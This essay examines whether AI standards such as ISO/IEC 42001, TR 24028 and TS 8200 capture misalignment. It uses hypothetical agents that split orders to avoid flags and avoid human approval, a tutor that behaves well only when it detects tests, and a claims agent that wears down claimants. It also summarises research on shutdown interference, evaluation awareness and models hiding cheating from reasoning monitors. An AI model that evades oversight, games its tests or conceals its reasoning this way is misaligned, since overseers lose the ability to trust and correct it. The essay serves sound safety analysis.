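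The IEC's dictionary, Electropedia, has a stricter definition from control theory. Under its entry *controllability* (2013), a controller must be able to move a system's state variables from an initial state to a desired final state in finite time by varying the system's inputs. An assessor who uses this definition must at least name the state that people want. The buyer can move the agent from "buying" to "stopped", so it is controllable between those two states. But if the desired state is "buying what greengrocers will take", and no setting on her dashboard produces it, the agent isn't controllable in that respect.

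The supplier could reveal the splitting with a different test, by lowering the threshold for flagging an order from £1,000 to £500 and offering the agent the same strawberries. If the agent now buys them in three orders of £400, it is responding to the flag. That still wouldn't prove that its goal is wrong, because an agent that served greengrocers perfectly could also learn that flags cause delays. An agent with the wrong goal should differ from that one in how it treats a takeover that would prevent a mistake.

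### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2017) analysed that difference in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to allow the action. The human knows whether the action is good for her, but the robot is unsure.

Suppose the fruit agent is considering a pallet of strawberries. There is a 60% chance that greengrocers will take them, for a profit of £100, and a 40% chance that they won't, for a loss of £120. If the agent aims at the firm's profit, its expected payoffs are:

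- Buy at once: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = £12
- Switch off: £0
- Wait for the buyer: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = £60

Waiting is best because the buyer blocks the purchase exactly when it would lose money. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action to the human, then:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting her choose, and the right side is the best the agent can expect if it decides alone. So an agent that has the right aim but is unsure how to achieve it has a reason to keep its off switch working.

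This reason can disappear if the agent is confident and asking has a cost. If the agent is 99% sure that the strawberries will sell, buying is worth £97.80 and waiting £99, so a £2 cost for asking would make it buy. The reason can also disappear if the buyer has poor judgement. In the original example, if she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth £(60 − 108*e*), which is less than the £12 from buying without asking if *e* is above about 44%.

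The agent that learned to collect bargains gets 50 points for buying the pallet at once, because the price is £50 below yesterday's. It gets them whether or not anyone eats the strawberries. Switching off gives it 0 points, and waiting for the buyer's decision gives 0.6 × 50 = 30, so the agent does better by avoiding that decision. Its doubt about what greengrocers want makes no difference, because what they want isn't part of its payoff.

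The supplier could try to remove this incentive by awarding points for blocked orders. If each blocked order earns 50 points, waiting is also worth 50, and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. If each earns 80, the agent earns more points by being stopped than by buying, so it would gain by proposing orders that look bad. The award has to equal exactly what the agent would otherwise have earned, so the supplier has to know that number.

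Trained systems don't necessarily calculate payoffs like this, and many have no way to affect their own off switch. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, while others let the shutdown go ahead. Neither condition in clause 5.1 of TS 8200 refers to what a system gains or loses when a controller steps in.

### Can someone be in control of a misaligned system?

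The buyer controls the agent in the sense that she can stop it, but she may not control what the firm buys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in the second sense, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer who manages his fields well and has a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

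One account gives four requirements for being in control. People must be able to set and reset their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the ability to react in time. The goals of their system's parts must also be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal.

TS 8200 covers much of the loop through observation and transitions, and it touches on capacity by considering the cost and timing of transfers. Neither of its two conditions for controllability corresponds to goal alignment. Under Chin and colleagues' account of control, the wholesaler could pass every handover test and still lack control of its fruit buying. They also point out that people can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, which describes the strawberry case better than an AI takeover does.

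Under such a broad definition, a late frost that stops the wholesaler from getting strawberries would also count as poor controllability, though most people wouldn't describe it that way. Standards writers therefore have good reason to keep a narrow term for the ability to intervene, as long as they don't treat it as a substitute for the broader one.

### Control and oversight

TS 8200 calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, so the two are evidently different. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them mainly by timing and function. Control happens before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what has happened or works at the level of policy and governance, and it leads to detection, remedies or incentives to improve.

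At the wholesaler, a spending cap and the stop button are forms of control, while a monthly review of wasted fruit is oversight. The dashboard flag falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood class such alerts as preventive oversight, but note that oversight can only prevent something if someone has a control to use. They also accept that the boundary between control and oversight depends on how people describe a system. For example, quality inspectors on a production line can count as part of the line or as a separate check on it.

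ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance of AI, defines oversight in a similar managerial way, as monitoring how an organisation carries out its policies so that it can adapt to change. A monthly review is more likely than a stop button to expose a wrong goal, because it covers the results of many orders. The reviewer can find the split purchases and the rotten fruit together, but only late, and only if they understand the agent well enough to ask why the two coincide.

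A firm might try to avoid the delay by having the buyer approve every order. At three orders a minute, she would have 20 seconds for each and 1,440 to decide in an eight-hour day. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely approves what a computer has decided provides only a "veneer" of oversight. They say control needs either limits defined in advance or human judgement in real time. If a system is fast and its goal is in doubt, human judgement is too slow, and the limits have to anticipate what the system might do.

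### Is control useful whatever the system's aim?

The best argument for controllability is that it doesn't require a diagnosis. The buyer can stop the strawberry orders without knowing whether the cause is a badly chosen score, a wrong learned goal, a currency bug or a stolen password. Relatedly, ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes controllability in clause 5.1 as potentially important for systems that developers can't fully explain or verify. On this view, the definition leaves out goals because people don't need to know whether a wrong goal caused the problem in order to intervene.

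This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer mechanisms that don't rely on the AI system's cooperation. If the firm's payment system caps spending on any one fruit at £3,000 a day, it will block an order over that limit even if the agent splits it up. An independent safety function can protect people from a truck with the wrong goal for the same reason. The cap also gives the firm time to retrain the agent.

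A cap on one kind of purchase doesn't correct the agent's goal. An agent that collects bargains may spend £3,000 on strawberries and then move on to cherries, so the firm would need a cap for every way of wasting money. The firm can also cap total spending, but a limit low enough to prevent serious waste may prevent ordinary business too.

Stopping a system is also useful only while people can manage without it. Suppose the wholesaler lays off its phone buyers because the agent does their work. Stopping the agent for an hour now leaves shops without fruit and costs £2,000, more than the £1,300 loss it would prevent. The buyer would be right to leave the agent running even if she were certain something was wrong, although the stop button would still pass every test.

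## Do "intended behaviour" and "predictability" capture misalignment?

A buyer who depends on a system too much to switch it off needs other reasons to believe it does what people intended. TR 24028 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, keeps that wording. This definition comes closer to alignment than the other terms do, because a system that competently does something nobody intended isn't reliable. But TR 24028 also explains reliability without mentioning intention. Predictability is weaker still, since a badly misaligned system can be very predictable.

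### Reliable at doing what?

Suppose a school buys an AI maths tutor to help with homework. The teachers want pupils to learn to solve problems on their own. In training, the supplier rewarded the tutor each time a pupil wrote down the right answer, so the tutor learned to give pupils the answers. It gives a hint the first time a pupil types "I'm stuck" and the full solution the second time.

Clause 9.7 of TR 24028, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes reliability as the ability to perform "required functions under stated conditions" for a specific period. ISO/IEC took this description from a standard on storage security. The clause then adds that, "in other words", a reliable AI system consistently produces the same outputs for the same inputs. The two descriptions aren't really equivalent, since a disk that returned the same wrong file every time would fit the second without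 performing its required function.

The tutor is reliable only in the restated sense. The same question followed by two complaints always produces the same solution, but the teachers didn't intend that behaviour.

A tutor can also show consistent intended behaviour but fail the same-outputs test. Tutors that use a language model often generate text with some randomness, so two pupils with the same difficulty may get different hints, even if both hints help. Clause 9.10.2.6 is less strict and allows that AI systems with variable results can still be useful for their intended purpose.

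The choice of definition matters because, under clause 9.1, nobody would consider an unreliable system trustworthy. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes a third definition, from ISO/IEC TS 5723, under which a reliable item performs "as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. The tutor meets this definition if the school's contract requires correct homework.

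Even the best of the three definitions, "consistent intended behaviour and results", doesn't specify whose intention counts. The supplier intended the tutor to produce correct homework, while the school intended students to learn. The definition does help by covering behaviour as well as results. If the supplier meant the tutor to reach correct answers through hints, a tutor that reached them another way would be unreliable by the supplier's own intention.

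Like the definition of trustworthiness, the definition of reliability also covers ordinary faults, such as freezing or getting fractions wrong, so calling the tutor "unreliable" doesn't show that it has the wrong aim.

### Can a misaligned system be predictable?

Clause 8.5 of TR 24028 describes predictability as people's ability to infer an AI system's next actions in a given environment. It adds that people trust a system if they can infer what it does, "even if one cannot explain why".

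The tutor does very well by this standard, since within a week every pupil knows that typing "I'm stuck" twice produces the solution. A good teacher would be less predictable because she would choose a different hint for each child.

ISO/IEC have good reasons to care whether people can predict a system's next action. Their main examples are self-driving cars and robots that work beside people, where somebody may get hurt if they misjudge what the machine is about to do. But predictable behaviour can still be bad. A driver who always jumps red lights is a bad driver, even though he is easier to avoid than one who does it occasionally.

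According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability as the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", a definition its drafters adapted from a report on privacy engineering. The original concerned assumptions about personal data "and its processing by a system". The AI version replaced the data and its processing with outputs, so it no longer covers what happens inside the system, where one might look for a learned goal.

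Misalignment makes a system unpredictable when it surprises people. If the teachers assume that the tutor only gives hints, they will predict its output wrongly. Once they learn how it actually behaves, they can predict it, although the tutor hasn't changed. Predictability therefore depends partly on what observers know, whereas alignment depends on what the system aims at and what people intended.

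Researchers sometimes define predictability more broadly. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it is the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. A school might be unable to guess a tutor's next hint but able to predict that the class will do better in the exam. This definition is more useful to the school because whoever chooses the indicators might choose learning. It still doesn't separate good aims from bad ones, since the school could also correctly predict that its pupils will learn very little.

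### Asking people to infer a goal

One measure of predictability in clause 9.10.5 of TR 24028 is how well people infer a robot's goals. Researchers can also ask people to predict its future actions, time their reactions, or track their gaze, on the assumption that people watch an unpredictable robot more often and for longer.

To score people's answers about a goal, the researchers need to know the right answer. They can look it up for a robot that follows explicit instructions, but for a trained system they would probably use the goal its designers intended, which can produce a perverse result.

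If 20 teachers watched recordings of the tutor and wrote down its goal, five might write that the goal is for the child to understand, and 15 that it is to get the right answer on the page. If the scoring treats the goal in the supplier's brochure as the correct answer, only 25% of the teachers count as correct, and the 15 who understood the tutor best lower its score.

But the same answers make a decent test for misalignment. When three-quarters of the observers independently infer a goal that nobody intended, the supplier has a reason to investigate. ISO/IEC already have this method, though they present it as a measure of something else.

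The method requires observers who don't know the intended goal beforehand and recordings that include cases where the possible goals lead to different actions. Reaction times and gaze would be much less useful, because a pupil who gets the full solution reacts quickly and hardly needs to look at the tutor again.

### What can verification and validation find?

According to a note in ISO/IEC 22989, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 reproduces, verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". Verification therefore can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong.

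Validation confirms that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. TR 24028 notes that verification shows that "the system was built right", and validation that "the right system was built". Validation can find a wrong specification only if someone states the intended use fully enough. The table applies both checks to the tutor, with invented results.

| Check | What the assessor compares the tutor with | Result | Outcome |
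|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Specification: at least 95% of questions end with a correct answer | 97% | Pass |
| Validation against the supplier's leaflet | "Helps pupils complete their maths homework" | Nearly all pupils complete it | Pass |
| Validation against the school's fuller statement | A week later, pupils can solve similar problems unaided at least as often as pupils who used a textbook | 40%, against 55% with a textbook | Fail |

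*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a real experiment, which gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils different kinds of help with maths. Pupils with a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version with safeguards, including hints from teachers, improved practice even more and largely removed the harm. An assessor who looked only at the practice sessions would have approved both tools.

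Suppliers have a lot of influence over validation because TR 24028 takes its definition of "intended use" from Guide 51, which defines it as use in accordance with the information provided with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. A supplier that writes "completes homework" in the leaflet for a tutoring system sets an easy target. Providing no information might lead to a stricter check, since people generally understand that a tutor is supposed to teach.

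Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" more narrowly, to mean evaluating a model on data that it didn't train on (TR 24028, clause 8.8.2.5). In *k*-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into *k* parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has served as the test. This shows whether the model's performance carries over to similar data. But if every session in the data is scored on correct homework, giving answers away will raise the tutor's score in all *k* tests. Comparing the tutor's results with "ground truth" may not help either, because ISO/IEC (2022) define it as the value attached to a labelled item and note that this may not match the real world. A supplier could therefore honestly tell the school that it has "validated" the tutor without checking whether pupils learn.

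Some of the testing methods in clause 9.10.2 would do better. One is to have an expert panel review the results of systems that replace expert judgement. A few maths teachers reading transcripts would soon object to the tutor giving away answers, whatever the specification required, although experts may disagree, according to the clause. Another method is a field trial, which compares a system with alternatives under real conditions, as the Turkish experiment did. The clause also lists the clinical investigations that regulators can require for medical AI, but a school would be unlikely to run anything as thorough for a homework tutor.

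ISO and IEC are also drafting a Technical Specification, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (ISO, 2025), which covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation for AI systems, including their interaction with non-AI components. ISO's second draft (2026) keeps that scope.

### Do explanations reveal the aim?

TR 24028 distinguishes causal, epistemic and justificatory explanations. A causal explanation of the tutor's behaviour is that a pupil's second "I'm stuck" triggers the full solution. An epistemic explanation would concern facts about the world, such as whether pupils who read a solution can then solve a similar problem. A justificatory explanation would give reasons for considering it good teaching to give the solution. In ISO/IEC's example, a causal explanation may show that gender weighed heavily in a credit decision, but it doesn't establish that a lender can justify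 the decision on that basis.

Asking for a justification is a good way to expose a wrong aim, because the supplier would have to argue to a maths teacher that the tutor should give away solutions. However, people can justify almost anything afterwards, and a language model can help them. Causal explanations are easier to check, because an assessor can remove the second "I'm stuck" from a session and see whether the tutor still gives the solution.

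People could also use Clause 9.3.3 to check for misalignment. An explanation given before use is meant to establish that the system "is well designed and serves its purpose", while one given afterwards accounts for a particular result. Ideally, the two are consistent. If the brochure advertises patient hints but the explanations of individual sessions repeatedly cite finishing the question quickly, the inconsistency is a warning.

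The vocabulary standard is less ambitious. ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as expressing the important factors that influence a system's results. According to a note, it should answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the course of action was necessarily optimal, which seems to leave out most of the justificatory kind. (NIST divides the subject differently, with explainability answering "how" and interpretability answering "why".)

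ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency as making appropriate information about a system available to stakeholders, and a note includes "design goals" in this information. Design goals are what the designers wanted, so publishing them gives an assessor something to compare the system with but doesn't reveal what the system learned.

### What if the system recognises the test?

Trustworthiness has to be "verifiable", and much of the evidence for AI systems comes from observing their behaviour in tests. This evidence is weaker if a system can distinguish tests from real use.

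Suppose the school complains, and the supplier retrains the tutor with a penalty for giving answers away. The supplier can only check sessions with simulated pupils, so it applies the penalty only there. The simulated pupils spell perfectly and never go off topic. The tutor learns to withhold answers from pupils who write like that, and keeps giving them to real children. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the training rewarded the difference in behaviour.

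Current evidence suggests that language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real interaction, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Models and humans both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

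A model that recognises a test when asked about it won't necessarily act differently because of it, but a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI gives evidence that some models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding important information from users. Across 26 kinds of test not used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, they found awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

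A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *a* be the share of test sessions that the retrained tutor recognises, and *d* the rate at which it gives answers away in sessions it takes to be real. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises, the testers will see a rate of:

(1 − *a*) × *d*

If *d* is 60% and the tutor recognises 95% of tests, the testers will see answers given away in only 3% of sessions. The rule of three also becomes weaker. After *n* sessions without a giveaway, the upper limit of 3/*n* applies to the rate in tests, so the limit for real use is:

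*d* ≤ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*))

With 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.1% if the tutor recognises no tests, 2% if it recognises 95% of them, and 100% if it recognises 99.9%. A limit of 100% means the tests provide no information about real use. The calculation assumes that the tutor never mistakes a real child for a simulated one. Such mistakes would make it behave better in use.

An assessor can't take *a* from the published scores, because it depends on the system and the tests. Many AI systems have no way to recognise a test. A small booking assistant that receives only a time and a pain score can't tell a tester from a patient. Testers can also make recognition harder, for example by replaying messages from real pupils. Behavioural tests are therefore worth running, but the more capable the system, the more an assessor needs to know about how realistic the tests were.

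### Evidence from outside the tests

One reply is that assessors don't have to rely on tests. NIST notes that people often assess the validity and reliability of deployed systems through ongoing testing or monitoring that confirms a system "is performing as intended". The contents list of ISO/IEC 22989, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), likewise gives "continuous validation" its own heading, after the one on operation and monitoring.

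Monitoring would work well for the tutor, because its ability to recognise simulated pupils gives it no advantage in real sessions. A teacher who read 50 transcripts in the first week would almost certainly notice the giveaways. Monitoring would be much less effective for a goal that rarely affects behaviour, or for irreversible harm.

Monitors can also read a model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But after they used the monitor to penalise the model for suspicious reasoning, the model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. A developer who trains a model this way may therefore lose the evidence that its reasoning provides.

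Interpretability research tries to find evidence inside the model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda (2025) trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its code more often when it was being evaluated. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they could make it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. A supplier might use this method to make the tutor less likely to recognise simulated pupils during testing. The researchers had trained the model to show this harmless behaviour, so they knew what to look for.

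*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder trial. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored it, then asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong. Three teams identified the hidden objective, using methods that included interpretability tools and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

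This gives transparency a more practical role than publishing design goals. Clause 9.2 of TR 24028 describes making models, data and training methods available for external inspection, which is roughly the access the successful teams had. The school's supplier may be reluctant to grant it, and under the clause, transparency has to fit with business interests and privacy.

The trial shows that assessors can sometimes find a learned goal before it does harm. If they found one in the tutor, they would have objective evidence that the tutor didn't meet the school's requirements. A search that found nothing would be much harder to interpret. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on goals they planted themselves, and don't know how often the methods miss a goal that arose by accident.

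## Would an ISO/IEC 42001 audit find a misaligned system?

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 would probably find a misaligned system only if the organisation had already decided to look for misalignment. The auditor examines which AI risks the organisation has identified, how it manages them, and whether its records confirm this. The auditor starts from documents whose contents are mostly decided by the organisation, while researchers who search for hidden objectives start from the model and its training data.

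### How the risk process works

Under clause 6.1.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the organisation sets "risk criteria" for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It determines its risks and opportunities based on the field in which it uses each AI system, the system's intended use and the organisation's wider circumstances.

Clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment. The organisation identifies risks that would help or hinder its AI objectives, and assesses the consequences they could have for itself, individuals and societies. Where it can, it estimates the "realistic likelihood" of each risk. It then compares each risk with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. The process must give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated.

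Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It compares those controls with the 38 in Table A.1 to check that it has not left out any necessary ones, then records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. Designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

Clause 6.1.4 also requires the organisation to carry out an impact assessment of how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies, and to consider the findings in its risk assessment.

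Clauses 8 to 10 require the organisation to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It must also decide what to monitor, audit itself and report to top management. When something doesn't meet a requirement, the organisation must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same problem could occur elsewhere.

This process would suit misalignment well enough, but every later step deals only with risks that somebody identified in an earlier one. A note to the definition of the statement of applicability requires the organisation to document "all identified risks", so a risk that nobody thought of leaves no gap for an auditor to notice.

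The reasons for excluding a control can also be circular. An organization may exclude a control if its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, so an assessment that missed misalignment can justify leaving out the controls that might have revealed it.

### Is a wrong goal a "risk"?

Clause 3.7 of 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is a deviation from the expected. A wrong learned goal fits this definition very well, because the developer doesn't know which goal training has produced, and the system may therefore do something other than what people expect.

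But an organisation may choose a narrower definition. A note to clause 6.1.1 lets it adopt "a vision of risk adapted to its context", and gives the definition in Guide 51 as one it could use. That definition would suit a maker of pallet trucks, but an insurer using it would miss most of what its claims agent does wrong, because Guide 51 doesn't count withheld money as harm. The impact assessment would partly make up for this, because the guidance on it (B.5.4) includes fairness and financial consequences among the areas to consider.

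The broad definition also covers welcome deviations, so a finance department that counted only the company's money might record the discouraging agent's saving of £480,000 per 1,000 claims as an opportunity. Clause 6.1.2 guards against this by requiring the organisation to assess consequences for individuals too.

That requirement can determine whether a precaution looks worthwhile. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that training has produced such an agent, and it could pay experienced staff £800 to recheck twenty withdrawn claims. If it counts the claimants' losses, the expected loss is £48,000 per 1,000 claims, and the check is well worth £800. If it counts only its own money, the check looks like a poor use of £800, because finding a problem would mean giving up a saving.

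### Which of the 38 controls could help?

None of the controls in Table A.1 mentions a model's own goals. Most require the organisation to define a process or document something, such as its computing resources or where its data came from. Several could still reveal that the claims agent is misaligned if people used them to check what goals it is pursuing.

| Control | What the guidance suggests | How it could expose the agent | Why it might not |
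|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.2, requirements | Revisit the requirements if the system can't operate as intended | The insurer adds "nobody with a valid claim gives up because of the agent" | Somebody has to notice the problem first |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Choose test data that represent the intended domain of use | Some simulated claimants lose heart after the second request for documents | Simulated claimants who never give up would all get paid |
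| A.6.2.6, monitoring | Include the needs and expectations of interested parties among the criteria | The insurer counts withdrawals as well as closed files | The insurer chooses the criteria |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Record inputs, times of use and outputs outside the intended range | An analyst sees that withdrawals tend to follow a third request | Each request on its own is within the range |
| A.3.3, reporting of concerns | Give staff a confidential route, with protection from reprisals | A claims handler reports what she has seen | She may never see the agent's messages |
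| A.8.3, external reporting | Let users and outsiders report adverse impacts such as unfairness | A claimant reports being worn down | People who think their claims are hopeless rarely write in |

Event logs are probably the most useful of these after the fact. Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to keep them at least while the system is in use, so an investigator with a suspicion could test it in an afternoon. Logs are much less useful for raising that suspicion, because the guidance recommends logging "outputs that fall out of the range of the intended operation", and the insurer intended its agent to send polite requests for a plumber's invoice.

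Under the guidance on suppliers (B.10.3), an insurer that buys its agent should require the supplier to take corrective action if the insurer considers that the agent doesn't perform as intended, or affects people in ways that conflict with the insurer's approach to responsible AI. So an insurer that discovers its agent has a wrong goal can require a correction even if the product meets its specification.

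### Where would the organisation get the idea?

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle, and the readiness of the technology. Misalignment would fit under some of them. A badly chosen reward is one of the "flaws in design" under the life cycle (C.3.6). A wrong learned goal could go under readiness (C.3.7), which includes "unknown factors" in less mature technology.

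These headings help a team classify a risk it has already thought of, but they are less likely to bring a new one to mind. For example, a project manager who reads "unknown factors" won't think of an agent that wears people down.

Annex B covers security better. Its design guidance and monitoring guidance both list three attacks: data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). A company with no security specialist would learn about these attacks from Annex B, but not that a system can score well on its reward by doing something nobody wanted.

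ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to a companion standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, for guidance on deciding how much risk to take, carrying out impact analyses, and understanding the objectives and risk sources in 42001's Annex C. All these references are in notes or in Annex C, which is informative, so an organisation can conform to 42001 without reading 23894, and even a clear warning in 23894 would not become a requirement of 42001.

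### The same agent at two insurers

Suppose two home insurers, Ashdown and Birch, have each trained the claims agent that discourages claimants. Both have a policy of settling claims fairly and fast, and both want ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Ashdown lists misalignment as a risk because one of its engineers once read about reward hacking. Birch doesn't list it because no one there has heard of it.

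| Step | Ashdown | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | At most 1% of people with valid claims may give up | Upheld complaints on at most 2% of claims; no serious data leaks |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | The agent may have learned to close files by putting people off. Nobody knows how likely this is, so Ashdown ranks it high | Late payments, leaked personal data, biased refusals |
| Controls (6.1.3) | Event logs and complaint monitoring, plus a control of its own: staff decide 20 withdrawn claims a month | Event logs and complaint monitoring |
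| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | People with valid claims may get nothing | People whose claims the agent wrongly refuses lose money, but can appeal |
| Monitoring (9.1) | Closed files, complaints and withdrawals | Closed files and complaints |
| After 1,000 claims | All 20 rechecked claims turn out to be valid | 93% of files closed in time; upheld complaints on 1.5% |

Ashdown discovers the problem within a month by following up every withdrawal. It finds that 27% of people with valid claims gave up, against its limit of 1%. Under clause 10.2 it has to react, so it pays the claimants, retrains the agent, and checks whether the agent that handles its car insurance does the same thing.

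At Birch, every figure is within its limit. The internal auditors confirm that staff collected the figures on time, and top management reviews a year of excellent results.

An outside auditor now visits both companies. At Birch she picks ten of the 1,000 claim files at random. Since 240 of them are valid claims that the claimants withdrew, the chance that she picks at least one is:

1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 94%

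So she very likely has the evidence of misalignment. In the file, she sees that the log is complete, that each message followed the approved style, and that the claimant closed the matter in eight days. ISO/IEC 42001 defines an audit as gathering evidence and evaluating it against "audit criteria". This file meets Birch's criteria, and a larger sample would give her more files that do.

Both companies could receive a certificate, and Ashdown wouldn't have needed to find anything to get one. It could have written "misalignment: unlikely, since the agent passed its tests" in the register, and its managers could have signed to accept the remaining risk. Listing a risk gives the organisation a reason to investigate, but how hard it investigates depends largely on criteria it sets itself.

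### Does Birch really conform?

A strict auditor could try to fail Birch. Its policy contains the word "fairly", and clause 6.1.2 requires Birch to have a process that identifies risks to its objectives. That process must be able to produce valid results, and the results don't seem valid if the assessment missed what happened to 240 people. A requirement can also be "generally implied", and people generally expect an insurer to pay valid claims.

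Birch has a fair answer to each point. It did consider fairness, in the form of biased refusals. The process must be designed to be valid, and Birch designed its process carefully, using a recognised method and qualified staff. On implied expectations, clause 4.2 lets an organisation determine which of its interested parties' requirements it will address through the management system. Birch failed to foresee a problem, which is hard to write up as a breach of a particular "shall". A thoughtful auditor who knew the insurance business might well ask about withdrawals, but another could skip the question and still do her job properly.

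If a claims handler reports the pattern, however, and Birch accepts that it breaks company policy, clause 10.2 applies in full. Birch would then have to correct the agent and record the steps it took, and the next auditor could fault Birch for doing nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore considerably better at making organisations deal with misalignment they know about than at making them find it.

### What does a certificate attest?

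The rules for certifiers are in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. ISO (2025) says the new standard is meant to ensure that these firms have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems.

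A certificate attests that the organisation's *management system* conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. A note on insurance in the final draft of 42006 makes this clear. A certifier must have cover for damage it might have to pay for, but "This is not product liability". It covers damage that arises when an organisation breaches its obligations under 42001. If Birch's agent leaves a family without money for a new ceiling, that does not by itself mean the certifier has failed.

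To keep certifiers independent, the draft bars them from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name. They may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions, so Birch's auditor could remark that withdrawals seem high but couldn't design the recheck for Birch.

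It also requires auditors to know about AI methods and terminology and the client's business sector, products and processes, though a team can share this knowledge among its members. The competence they need depends partly on the "technical area", which might be natural language processing, fraud detection or both. A team with these skills could understand reward hacking. But 42006 also takes its terms from 42001 and ISO/IEC 22989, so the auditors, like Birch, have no standard term for a wrong goal.

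Auditors also have limited time. The edition that ISO/IEC published in July 2025 has a normative annex on audit time, and the draft's procedure apparently starts from the number of people who work on the AI life cycle, then adjusts for other factors. A company with ten employees can run an agent that deals with a million customers, and it could get a fairly short audit unless the adjustments add a lot of time.

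### What happened at a certified AI developer

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had received accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, and described itself as one of the first frontier AI developers to do so. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also lists the company under the standard.

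Anthropic says the certificate validates that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, including testing and monitoring to "verify systems behave as intended". An auditor can confirm that such processes exist, but that doesn't mean Schellman verified how the models behave. Schellman did its work for that first certificate before 42006 existed, so it can't have followed the new rules.

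Like Ashdown, Anthropic names misalignment as a risk. The first threat model in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and separately that the expected harm from misalignment confined to certain contexts is low. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

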